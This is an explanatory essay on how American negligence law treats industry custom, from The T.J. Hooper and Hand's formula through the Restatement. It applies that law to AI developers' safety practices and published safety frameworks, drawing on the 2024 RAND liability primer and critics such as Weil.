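# Conor Downey and co-authors on industry safety practices as a legal standard of care

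## How American negligence law used industry custom before AI

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 65-page primer for AI developers and policymakers by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. They argue that if a model causes harm, a court is more likely to find its developer negligent if the developer skipped safety practices common in its industry without substituting anything comparably rigorous. American judges developed the rule behind that claim long before large AI models existed, in disputes over such things as coal barges and bathtub doors.

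### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law, which is mostly made by judges, lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Its rules are general, so they apply to new activities without new legislation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes tort law as governing a new technology automatically, before any statute deals with it.

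Negligence, the tort of causing injury by failing to take reasonable care, is the broadest part of that law. The plaintiff (the person who sues) must prove every element of the claim. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a guide for lay readers, lists these as a duty to take reasonable precautions, a breach of that duty, and an injury that the breach actually and proximately caused. Plaintiffs who have suffered physical harm seldom have trouble establishing duty, because people and companies owe one another reasonable care by default. Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care. Actual cause means that the injury would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. Proximate cause limits liability, roughly, to injuries that were a foreseeable result of the carelessness.

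Courts consider industry custom, meaning a precaution or practice that most or many firms in a line of business follow, when deciding whether a defendant breached the duty of care. They ask what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant sincerely believed. Law schools teach this standard through *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a landowner whose hayrick caught fire and damaged nearby buildings. His neighbors had warned him repeatedly, but he thought the rick was safe. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that he had also departed from the common practice for managing hay. The court ruled against him and refused to judge him by his own best judgment. It said such a standard would be as variable as the length of each person's foot, in a passage reprinted in H2O's open casebook *The Modern Negligence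 Standard*.

In most American negligence trials, the judge explains the standard of care and a jury of laypeople decides whether the defendant met it. Solomon, in an article on juries in tort cases, writes that juries have more power over questions of law in these cases than in any other field. Solomon doubts that jurors are especially good at identifying social norms, and proposes that courts presume in favor of signs of those norms, such as statutes and custom. Under current practice, two juries can hear similar evidence and reach different verdicts.

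Differences among state laws add to the uncertainty. Each state has its own tort law, and courts decide which state's law governs a dispute by applying choice-of-law rules, which depend partly on where the harm occurred. There is therefore no single American rule on custom, although most states follow the same general approach.

### Hand's test

Learned Hand, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, gave "reasonable care" its best-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew, moving barges in New York Harbor, set adrift the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour. The man who should have been watching her had gone ashore, and she sank. Had her owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Hand answered with three quantities, which Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a summary for law students, sets out in his letters. B is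 the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L

Suppose a tug owner is deciding whether to equip a tug with a radio that can pick up storm warnings. In this invented example, a working set costs $300 a year, and the warnings reduce the yearly chance of losing a $50,000 tow by one percentage point. The set therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year, so an owner who goes without it is negligent. Going without it would be reasonable if the set cost $700, or if it cost $300 but reduced the chance of loss by only half a percentage point, which would save $250 a year. The calculation counts only the part of the risk that the precaution removes, which is often much smaller than the whole.

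Courts rarely have numbers like these, and jurors do not need them to reach a verdict. The formula is mostly useful as a list of what to weigh. It also helps explain why lawyers care so much about what other firms do. If most of a defendant's competitors pay for a precaution, they have presumably judged it worth the price.

### *The T.J. Hooper*

Hand had faced the question of custom fifteen years earlier, in a case about such radios. On March 7, 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia for New York and New England in fair weather, each towing three barges loaded with coal. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on March 10, after the tugs had taken off their crews.

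Four other tugs, also pulling three loaded barges each, had left the Virginia Capes on the same afternoon. All four put into the breakwater on March 8. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, heard from the masters of three of them, the *Mars*, the *Waltham* and the *Menominee*. Each had picked up a radio forecast of rising easterly winds. Other things had also influenced them, including the sight of other tugs heading in, but Coxe concluded that none of them would have stopped without the forecasts. He found nothing in the sky or the barometer that night that should have sent a careful master to shelter, so the negligence charge against the two tugs depended entirely on their radios.

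The government broadcast a weather forecast from Arlington twice a day. The tug *Hooper* had a radio receiver that was practically useless even before the voyage, and the *Montrose* had a home-made one that did not work properly. Both receivers belonged to the captains; the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. The captains' testimony established factual causation. The captain of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have gone in if he had heard the reports, and the captain of the *Hooper* said much the same before hedging.

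No statute required the owner to provide a radio, and Coxe based the duty largely on custom. The master of the *Menominee* had testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe thought the practice close to universal. On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) read the same evidence differently. Coxe had noted that many of the radios were the masters' private property. Hand wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. He therefore saw no general custom among owners, so the tugs' owner could say that it had done what nearly every other owner did.

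Hand held the tug owner liable anyway. An adequate radio set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Tugs towing half a mile of laden barges have little power to maneuver, and the broadcasts warned them of dangers they could not learn of any other way. Hand was already weighing all the factors in his later negligence formula, though he did not express them algebraically. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An industry may not decide for itself what counts as reasonable care, and some precautions are so imperative that a firm has no excuse for omitting them even if all its competitors do too.

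Those lines made the case famous, and they go further than its facts. Hurwitz and Lu say the industry's custom was not to carry radios, and students often learn the case that way. Hand himself said there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had sets and some did not. He reasoned that where some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the rest too slack. That narrower ground was enough to decide the appeal, and it gives weight to a precaution that only part of an industry has adopted. Hand also put unusual trust in the masters who had sheltered, treating them as impartial experts who had formed their opinion on the spot and acted on it. The case was in admiralty, so no jury weighed the evidence. Both barges had been unfit for the voyage, and Coxe had divided the damage to the cargo between their owner and the owner of the tugs.

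### The rule today

Hand's position has become the orthodox one. Its standard modern statement comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. A Restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it, but judges cite Restatements often. The Institute adopted the relevant part of its *Restatement (3d) on Torts* in 2005 and published it in 2010.

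Under Section 13, compliance with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent but "does not preclude a finding of negligence," as quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but the jury may still find that the defendant took reasonable care. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by the state's legal database, NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs or standards "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive."

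Evidence of custom can decide whether a plaintiff's case goes to a jury. In July 1976, a glass bathtub door shattered in a New York apartment building and injured a tenant, Vincent Trimarco. He offered evidence that landlords had for years been installing shatterproof materials instead of ordinary glass. The jury awarded him $240,000, but a divided intermediate court dismissed the case. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, New York's highest court held, in an opinion by Fuchsberg (1982), that the evidence of custom was enough to send the case to a jury, but it ordered a new trial because of an error involving other evidence.

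Fuchsberg also gave three reasons why custom deserves weight. It reflects the judgment and experience of many people. It bears directly on feasibility, since a landlord can hardly call safety glass impractical when other landlords use it. And a common practice gives everyone in the trade a chance to learn of the safer method, so a defendant who did not know of it was probably careless. The practice must be well enough defined, within the same line of business, that a court can fairly expect the defendant to have heard of it, but it need not be universal.

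Custom is still an unreliable measure of what care requires. A firm may depart from a custom because it has found something better. An entire trade may also be careless, and the California Supreme Court has held that a business cannot justify a lack of ordinary care by showing that others in the same business were just as careless. If following custom were a complete defense, the firms in an industry could keep their legal obligations low by all taking few precautions. The danger is greatest when the likely victims are strangers, who have no say in what a company spends on safety, or customers who know far less about the risk than the company does.

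The same reasoning suggests that, under section 13, departing from custom is in practice stronger evidence of negligence than following custom is of reasonable care. When most of an industry takes a precaution despite the immediate cost, that is good evidence that the precaution is worth having. But when most of an industry omits one, the only reason may be to save money.

### Where an outside standard counts for more

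Courts have traditionally deferred more to the customs of doctors than to those of tug owners. In a malpractice suit, the profession's custom sets the standard of care, so a physician who followed it has ordinarily met the standard. Hurwitz and Lu give two reasons for this. Judges and jurors lack the knowledge to second-guess a surgeon and rely on expert witnesses to explain what competent practice is. Medicine also regulates itself, and its members answer to licensing boards as well as courts. Most people who build AI systems don't belong to a profession like this, since, as Hurwitz and Lu observe, computer science and engineering generally require no license. An AI company would therefore struggle to claim the same rule.

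Even in medicine, courts do not always defer to custom. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye specialists negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, despite undisputed testimony that the profession did not routinely test people under forty. Few courts followed the decision at the time. The American Law Institute has since moved partly in that direction. Its Restatement of Medical Malpractice, completed in 2024, adopts a "reasonable physician" standard. According to *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a law-school teaching page, customary practice informs that standard but does not determine it. Custom still determines the standard of care in many states.

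A safety statute can bind a defendant more strictly than industry custom. Under section 14 of the Restatement, a defendant who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and the victim belongs to the class of people it was meant to protect. The jury does not weigh whether the conduct was otherwise reasonable. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The usual example is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), in which New York's highest court held that traveling at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. Six years later, in *Brown v. Shyne*, the same court declined to extend the idea to a man who had injured a patient while practicing medicine without a license, because breaking the licensing law did not show that he had treated the patient carelessly.

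Not every state accepts negligence per se, and those that do recognize excuses, including a reasonable attempt to comply. But where the doctrine applies, proving that competitors broke the same law does not help a defendant. Obeying the statute is not a complete defense either, because courts generally treat statutory requirements as a minimum. The radio law in force in 1928 required steamers carrying fifty or more people to have transmitters for calling for help. It did not cover the *Hooper* or the *Montrose*, but both courts still held their owner liable.

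## What the 2024 RAND primer argued about AI safety practices

The primer applies this body of law to companies that build large AI models. RAND issued it through its Global and Emerging Risks division as research report RR-A3084-1. Ketan Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School, wrote it with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. Smith is a RAND policy analyst with a law degree from Columbia, according to his Lawfare author page. The three present their conclusions jointly.

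They wrote for readers without legal training. The report's longest chapter, on negligence, follows a technical review and an introduction to tort law. Shorter chapters cover defective products, abnormally dangerous activities, public nuisance and two possible defenses. The defenses are the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. The authors condense their argument about safety practices in the summary's key findings, which a law blog reprinted in a post titled *AI Liability*.

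### From common practice to negligence

AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care, so the harder question is what counts as a breach. The 2024 RAND primer argues that industry custom helps answer it. If most or many developers take a certain precaution, the primer says, courts will typically see "strong evidence that failing to take this precaution is negligent." A developer can respond that it took a different but comparably rigorous precaution.

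Ramakrishnan had made much the same claim a few months earlier with van der Merwe and Anderljung in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), an article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They called a failure to follow safety customs and best practices "strongly probative of negligence." Both statements leave the verdict to the jury, though they may be slightly stronger than the case law supports. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported technology cases and found that departing from a standard is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. Courts also consider whether the standard applied to that defendant and that risk, and what people knew at the time.

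The primer lists precautions that developers can take. They can evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities and have testers attack it to find failures, a practice called red-teaming. They can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, to limit unsafe behavior. If customers use the model through an API, which connects them to a copy on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor their use and intervene. Developers can also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Finally, they can install safeguards against misuse and release the model in a way that makes those safeguards hard for outsiders to remove. Preventing removal is hardest for a developer that publishes its weights, since anyone who downloads them can retrain the model.

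The key findings describe these measures both as "common safety practices" and as "industry-leading" ones, but a precaution that only the most careful company takes is not yet a custom. The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that the law would expect a reasonable AI modeler to know commonly used techniques, but not to adopt cutting-edge research that is not well established in practice. Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* gives some weight to a precaution that only part of an industry has adopted, though a plaintiff has a much easier case when four competitors took it than when one did.

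### What developers were doing and promising in 2024

In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that several companies had started to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards, and that best practices were "emerging." Companies had also publicly promised to take safety precautions that no law required.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a set of these promises at the White House. They agreed to have employees and outsiders red-team their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities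 it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also agreed to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. They had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey discuss practices and standards in their key findings but mention neither set of promises there. By their reasoning, a promise alone would not establish a custom. A custom counts as evidence largely because companies have paid for the precaution, and a promise costs them little until they have to keep it. A plaintiff trying to prove that red-teaming was customary would therefore need evidence that the signatories had done it.

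The promises could still help a plaintiff in other ways. A company that had signed them would find it awkward to tell a jury that red-teaming was impractical or that it had never considered the risk. Even a company that had not signed would struggle to claim ignorance of a precaution its main competitors had publicly endorsed.

### Foreseeable misuse and a rising bar

Many of the worst harms that developers fear would involve a criminal or terrorist using their models. According to Downey and co-authors, most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to do harm if that possibility was reasonably foreseeable. They argue that precautions against misuse help prove foreseeability, because a developer can't easily say that nobody could have expected a particular kind of attack when several leading competitors have built safeguards against it. Those safeguards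 can also be evidence that a company without them could have done something about the danger.

The primer qualifies this argument by noting that many of the risks are new and have not yet materialized, which a defendant can cite as a sign that they were unforeseeable. Some courts impose liability for misuse only if it was especially foreseeable, and others refuse to impose liability even when the misuse was plainly foreseeable. States have split this way over gun manufacturers, and Downey and co-authors would not be surprised to see them split over AI.

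Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, because the records might later help a plaintiff. Industry custom partly offsets this, but only while most developers keep testing for a danger. A company that avoids looking for it has then departed from common practice, and a plaintiff can use its lack of records against it.

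The authors also suggest that developers and advocates who want safer AI development can devise new safety procedures, use them, publicize them and have industry bodies adopt them formally. As the procedures spread, courts may measure other developers against them. A careful company can therefore put legal pressure on competitors that would rather not spend money on safety. Hurwitz and Lu cite the Frontier Model Forum, a group supported by AI companies, which already put identifying best practices and supporting safety standards at the top of its mission.

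The standard of care may not rise, though. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a possible "contagion effect," in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' incentive to be careful. If enough developers dropped a test to keep up with a faster rival, a plaintiff could no longer say that most of the industry ran it.

### One test and five developers

A hypothetical case shows how the argument would work in court. Five companies sell models that can write software. Four of them spend $2 million on each new model to test whether it can break into hospital networks. The fifth skips the test. A criminal uses the fifth company's model to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient who is injured as a result sues the company.

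The four competitors' tests help the patient because they suggest that the industry expected this kind of attack, that the test was affordable, and that a reasonably careful developer would have run it. The company may reply that the test was useless, and the jury may agree, but the company has to explain why four competitors kept paying for it.

The patient must also prove that the test would probably have revealed the danger and that the company would probably have responded by withholding the model or adding safeguards. Proving that the company was careless and that its model contributed to the attack is not enough to establish causation. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's view that the opacity of AI models will often make this link hard to prove, but replies that courts relax the burden when a whole class of deserving plaintiffs would otherwise fail. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a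 federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this version of the rule is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. The patient could not count on every state court to follow it.

If the fifth company had hired security specialists to spend three weeks using the model to attack a replica of a hospital network, it would have departed from the custom, but it could argue that its method was just as likely to catch the problem. Expert witnesses would compare the two methods. The company would want good records of what the specialists tried and what it did with their findings. If they had attacked only a replica of a bank, their work would be a poor substitute for the customary practice in this patient's case.

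Finally, suppose that none of the five companies ran the test. Industry custom now favors the defendant, but the patient can still win by showing that the whole industry was careless. If the $2 million test would have reduced the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, it would have prevented an expected loss of $5 million, and omitting it was negligent under Hand's formula. The patient would have to prove roughly those numbers without being able to point to a competitor that ran the test. Much would depend on whether the test was available. If a government laboratory had been offering it for a year, the jury might well blame all five companies. If it had appeared only in a recent research paper, Choi's limit on what developers must know would help the defense.

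### Weil's objection

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, objects that too many companies escape liability under negligence law by following ordinary practice. As he reads current law, a developer is liable only if it omits a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. His example was GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. If OpenAI did all the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations, and someone then got around the safeguards and used the model to run a huge scam, OpenAI would probably not be liable. Weil thinks this would likely be true even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

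Weil traces the problem to the narrow questions that courts ask about breach. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or required such a large car. Weil expects that courts likewise won't examine the decision to train and release a poorly understood model. He argues that because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, even the best available precautions may be inadequate, and the responsible choice may be to wait. During the debate over a California AI bill, Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and this materially contributed to the harm. Weil criticizes this proposal and would instead hold developers strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm however careful they were.

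Weil and the primer's authors agree about a company that skips a standard precaution and differ mainly over one that takes them all. The usual reply to Weil is the rule of *The T.J. Hooper*, which Choi applies directly to AI: complying with industry standards is not sufficient if the entire industry "lags behind acceptable levels of precaution." This answers Weil when the industry has neglected a precaution it could have taken, but it is a weaker answer when nobody knows of one that would have worked.

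For that situation, Ramakrishnan (2026) replies instead that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges may decline to second-guess a driver's choice of route because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan thinks society has not similarly accepted the release of AI models that carry a significant risk of behaving dangerously. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had no way to reduce that risk would invite punitive damages.

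This is a good answer to Weil's strongest claim, that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release, but it is weaker as a forecast of what courts will do. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them, and his precedents concern things like drugs, whose dangers courts have long assessed. A plaintiff whose case depends on the release decision would run a greater risk of losing than one who can point to a test that four competitors ran.

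Ramakrishnan also sees a benefit in giving companies credit for good practice. Under negligence law, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that meeting or exceeding best practices will give them some protection in court. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't make that argument. The difference matters when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, a limit on liability that the primer also acknowledges. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can choose among three safety programs. The table uses his figures to calculate each program's expected cost to the developer, which can lose no more than its $5 billion.

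| Program | Price | Remaining risk | Expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic program is the cheapest for the developer. If courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, the advanced program becomes the cheapest. Ramakrishnan says negligence law would also provide a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but his figures do not support this for a company that considers only expected cost. Even if courts required the comprehensive program, it would cost the company $200 million, while the basic program would cost $60 million. Yet moving from the advanced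 program to the comprehensive one would prevent $800 million of expected damage for an extra $150 million. A recognized standard of practice can improve a developer's incentives, but only if meeting the standard costs the developer less than falling short of it, and the developer's assets limit how much it would pay in damages.

Weil's own remedy for harms too large to pay for is to make developers pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He acknowledges that this depends on having enough of these near misses. It could work if there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, but probably not if there were only ten.

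### Whether so few companies can have a custom

The coastal tug operators and New York landlords in the older cases belonged to large, settled trades. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they change their methods often. A defendant could argue that what four companies happened to do in a given year is not a custom. Hurwitz and Lu give this view some support. They observe that AI standards are appearing before the field has stable engineering norms or much experience of accidents. They expect courts to use these standards mainly as evidence, for instance to support an expert's testimony or to show that a precaution was feasible, and not as a definition of what the law requires. That is compatible with the primer's argument, but it makes the outcome of any single case harder to predict.

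Disagreement among experts is probably a bigger problem than the number of companies. Choi points out that people have long tried and failed to define reasonable practice in ordinary software development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lists broad principles such as safety and fairness in its AI guidance but acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure them. But Choi thinks commercial AI developers probably agree on a good deal, because they use similar techniques and their community is small and hard to enter. The small size of the field also makes it easier to show that a defendant knew what its competitors were doing.

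Independent experts are scarce because the AI safety field is small. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to AI companies. Courts would depend on these researchers to explain what careful development looks like.

Choi also considers judging AI developers by customary care, as courts have traditionally judged doctors. A developer that followed one of several accepted schools of thought would then have met its duty, even if the other schools strongly disagreed. Choi thinks this may suit a field whose methods are still changing. Experts would have to testify about the industry's practices, and obviously unacceptable conduct would still breach the duty. This approach would make Weil's objection much harder to answer, because a company that followed an accepted practice would have met its duty even if the practice was inadequate.

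Under the ordinary standard, a custom is easier to prove when a plaintiff describes it in general terms. By 2024 a plaintiff could plausibly have said that leading developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities before release. The plaintiff would have had much more trouble showing that those developers agreed on which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out those capabilities, or what result should stop a release. Under the primer's argument, a developer that does no testing therefore faces more legal risk than one that tests badly.

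## Developers who fall short of their own published precautions

The primer's key findings, reprinted in *AI Liability*, concern developers that skip precautions common in their industry. A developer can also skip a precaution that it has publicly promised to take. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to have outside specialists attack every new model for six weeks, while its competitors have their own staff do this for two weeks. If the specialists get only three weeks, the company has broken its promise but still done more than its competitors. A competitor that did no testing, and had never promised any, would have departed from industry custom without breaking a promise.

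In those findings, Downey and his co-authors draw conclusions about developers who skip customary industry precautions, but not about developers who fail to follow their own published ones. Any view of how courts would treat the second group is an inference from general tort law, including older decisions about a puddle in a shop and a speeding police car.

Some of the promises are specific enough that a court could tell if a developer broke them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that the frameworks set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's safeguards are insufficient. Other promises are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve companies, found that they tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. A plaintiff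 would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

### Whether a company's own rules show what care requires

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The store's manual told employees to clean up spills immediately and never leave one unattended. The trial judge told jurors that the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognized as ordinary care. The jury put her damages at $600,000 and reduced the award to $420,000 because it found her 30 percent at fault. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Boehm, held that the instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial.

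Boehm reasoned that a company may write rules stricter than ordinary care requires, or write them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping its merchandise clean. He added that because the standard of care is objective, a company's belief that it should do more than the law requires should not count against it, just as its belief that it was careful is no defense. Boehm approved of this rule because it lets companies adopt best practices without turning each one into "a legal norm." If every internal rule became a legal minimum, lawyers would advise companies to write fewer of them.

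Wal-Mart had agreed to let the jury see the manual, and the court accepted that such rules are admissible. The trial court erred by telling jurors what to infer from the manual. A later opinion (Indiana Courts, 2010) applied the same reasoning to an elementary school. It criticized an instruction that let jurors find the school negligent merely because it had not, for instance, put together a first-aid team.

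New York law is harder on plaintiffs. In *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), which Boehm cited, the state's highest court said that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A New York judge may therefore have to work out what reasonable care requires before deciding whether the jury can consider the rule.

California gives internal rules more weight. Arthur Dillenbeck died after a police car answering a bank-robbery call collided with his car at a Los Angeles intersection in 1962. Police training bulletins advised officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against the signal. The officer said he had been going 30, and several witnesses said 40 to 60. The trial judge kept the bulletins from the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two. The California Supreme Court reversed that judgment in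 *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968).

Justice Tobriner held that an employer's safety rule is evidence of what due care requires, because the employer has already weighed the public's safety against getting the job done. The employer can still tell the jury that it wrote the rule out of excessive caution, or that the rule did not suit the circumstances. The city objected that the bulletins were only guidance, and two dissenting justices agreed, comparing them to written lectures. Tobriner replied that a guideline that leaves room for discretion is still evidence if it shows specifically how the employer balanced safety against efficiency.

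A safety framework that specifies which test result will stop a release fits that description well. One of Boehm's reasons applies awkwardly to it, since safety frameworks aren't written to keep merchandise clean. But his worry about discouraging high standards applies fully, and a developer could argue that it had promised more than the law required. That defense might sound weak if the developer had told the public the precaution was necessary.

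Most states probably fall between New York and California. The official Massachusetts *Guide to Evidence Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025) treats an employee's violation of an employer's safety rules as evidence of negligence, though not conclusive. It also allows evidence of a company's unwritten customary practice, citing the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006), a criminal case in which the court held that a company can be guilty of motor vehicle homicide through a driver's negligence. A developer that had always run a certain test, then skipped it once to meet a launch date, could therefore face the same argument even if it had never promised to run the test.

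### Feasibility, knowledge and causation

A published promise can help prove that a precaution was feasible. The plaintiff has to show that the developer could have taken the precaution at a reasonable cost when it made its decision, and that a reasonable developer would have done so. A promise suggests the company thought the precaution practical, but a record of taking it with earlier models would be much better evidence. Even a standard published after the fact can help. Hurwitz and Lu describe *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), in which a federal appeals court let the plaintiff use a later industry standard to show that a more stable design had been possible.

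The promise can also be evidence of what the company knew. The plaintiff must prove that the developer knew, or should have known, of the danger before the injury occurred. Downey and co-authors also cite *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), in which Mississippi's highest court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. The timing is easier to prove when the developer published its own framework before releasing the model. Under *Dillenbeck*, jurors may judge a defendant with special knowledge against a reasonable person with the same knowledge. But the danger the developer knew about must be the one that led to the injury. A promise to test whether a model helps with biological weapons is little evidence that the company expected an attack on a hospital's computers.

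The plaintiff must then connect the missing precaution to the injury. In the case of the patient hurt when a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital, a framework that commits the company to withhold any model that fails a test can help show that the company would have acted on a bad result. The company could hardly say that it would have released the model anyway without admitting that it never meant to keep its word. If the company promised only to "develop mitigations," the patient would have to show what those mitigations would have been and that they would have stopped this criminal.

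Some victims would not know which developer to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model.

### A promise as a duty to protect others

A plaintiff could also argue that the developer took on a legal duty by making the promise. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who undertakes services for another person, and should recognize that those services are necessary to protect a third person, can be liable to that third person for performing them carelessly. Section 43 of the *Restatement (Third)* states a similar rule for services that the provider knows or should know will reduce a risk to others. The plaintiff must show that the carelessness caused physical harm, and must also show one of three things: the carelessness increased the risk, the defendant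 had taken over a duty that someone else owed the victim, or somebody relied on the undertaking.

These conditions are hard for a stranger to meet. A company that publishes a framework may not be providing a service to anyone. Section 43 compares the risk with what it would have been if the company had promised nothing, so a company that promised a test and never ran it may not have increased the risk. The injured patient has probably never read the framework. The strongest case would involve a hospital that bought the model and canceled its own security test because the developer had promised to run one. The patient could then point to the hospital's reliance.

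Hurwitz and Lu found one decision that shows the difficulty, *In re Syngenta* (2017), in which a federal court in Kansas refused to find that a seed company had assumed a duty by allegedly undertaking to follow an industry policy. The plaintiffs claimed only economic loss, so someone with a physical injury would have a better argument. But an assumed duty adds little for most victims of a misused model. Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to people they might foreseeably injure, so the plaintiff's main problem is proving breach and causation.

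### Deception and punitive damages

Customers and investors can sue over a false statement without proving that the precaution was part of ordinary care. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), which Hurwitz and Lu also discuss, a federal court in Maryland allowed expert opinions that a company had advertised compliance with a safety standard without testing for it. A customer suing for fraud generally has to prove that the statement was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the customer relied on it and lost something as a result. Some consumer-protection statutes relax these requirements.

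Investors face similar hurdles under federal securities law. They must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to the share price, that they relied on it when they traded, and that it caused their financial loss. They recover only the loss on their shares, so a securities suit would not compensate the patient in the hospital.

Wording matters greatly in both kinds of suit. A single untested model can disprove "We test every model before release," which is a statement of fact, whereas "We will test every model" is a promise, and breaking it is fraud only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it. A company that honestly changed its mind would have a defense, at least until it repeated the promise after deciding to abandon it.

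A broken promise could also increase the damages a losing developer pays. Punitive damages usually require proof of something like conscious disregard for other people's safety, and California requires that proof to be clear and convincing. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages when the defendant complied with safety standards, as a federal court in Georgia did for a forklift maker in 2015. Other courts have counted a defendant's failure to adopt known safety guidance against it. An email in which executives canceled a promised test after reading about the danger would be especially damaging. The plaintiff would still have to prove the underlying claim, including causation, before a jury could award punitive damages.

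### What 107 decisions found about standards

To see how courts treat these arguments, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near words such as "liability" and "design defect," then read the results to find cases in which a standard mattered to the court's reasoning. They found 107, involving products such as ladders, forklifts and electrical equipment. They call the sample too small for econometric analysis and do not present it as comprehensive. It contains only reported decisions, so it leaves out cases that settled without one.

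Downey and co-authors found that defendants almost never won a case just by complying with a standard and rarely lost one just by violating it. Legislatures created the main exceptions. Michigan, for example, once gave makers of federally approved drugs an almost complete defense. Courts treated internal company policies as relevant but not decisive, as in *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022). In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), references to outside safety standards in a company's documents supported an inference that the company took those standards seriously, even though the parties disputed whether the standards applied. A court might draw the same inference about a developer that cites a government framework in its safety plan.

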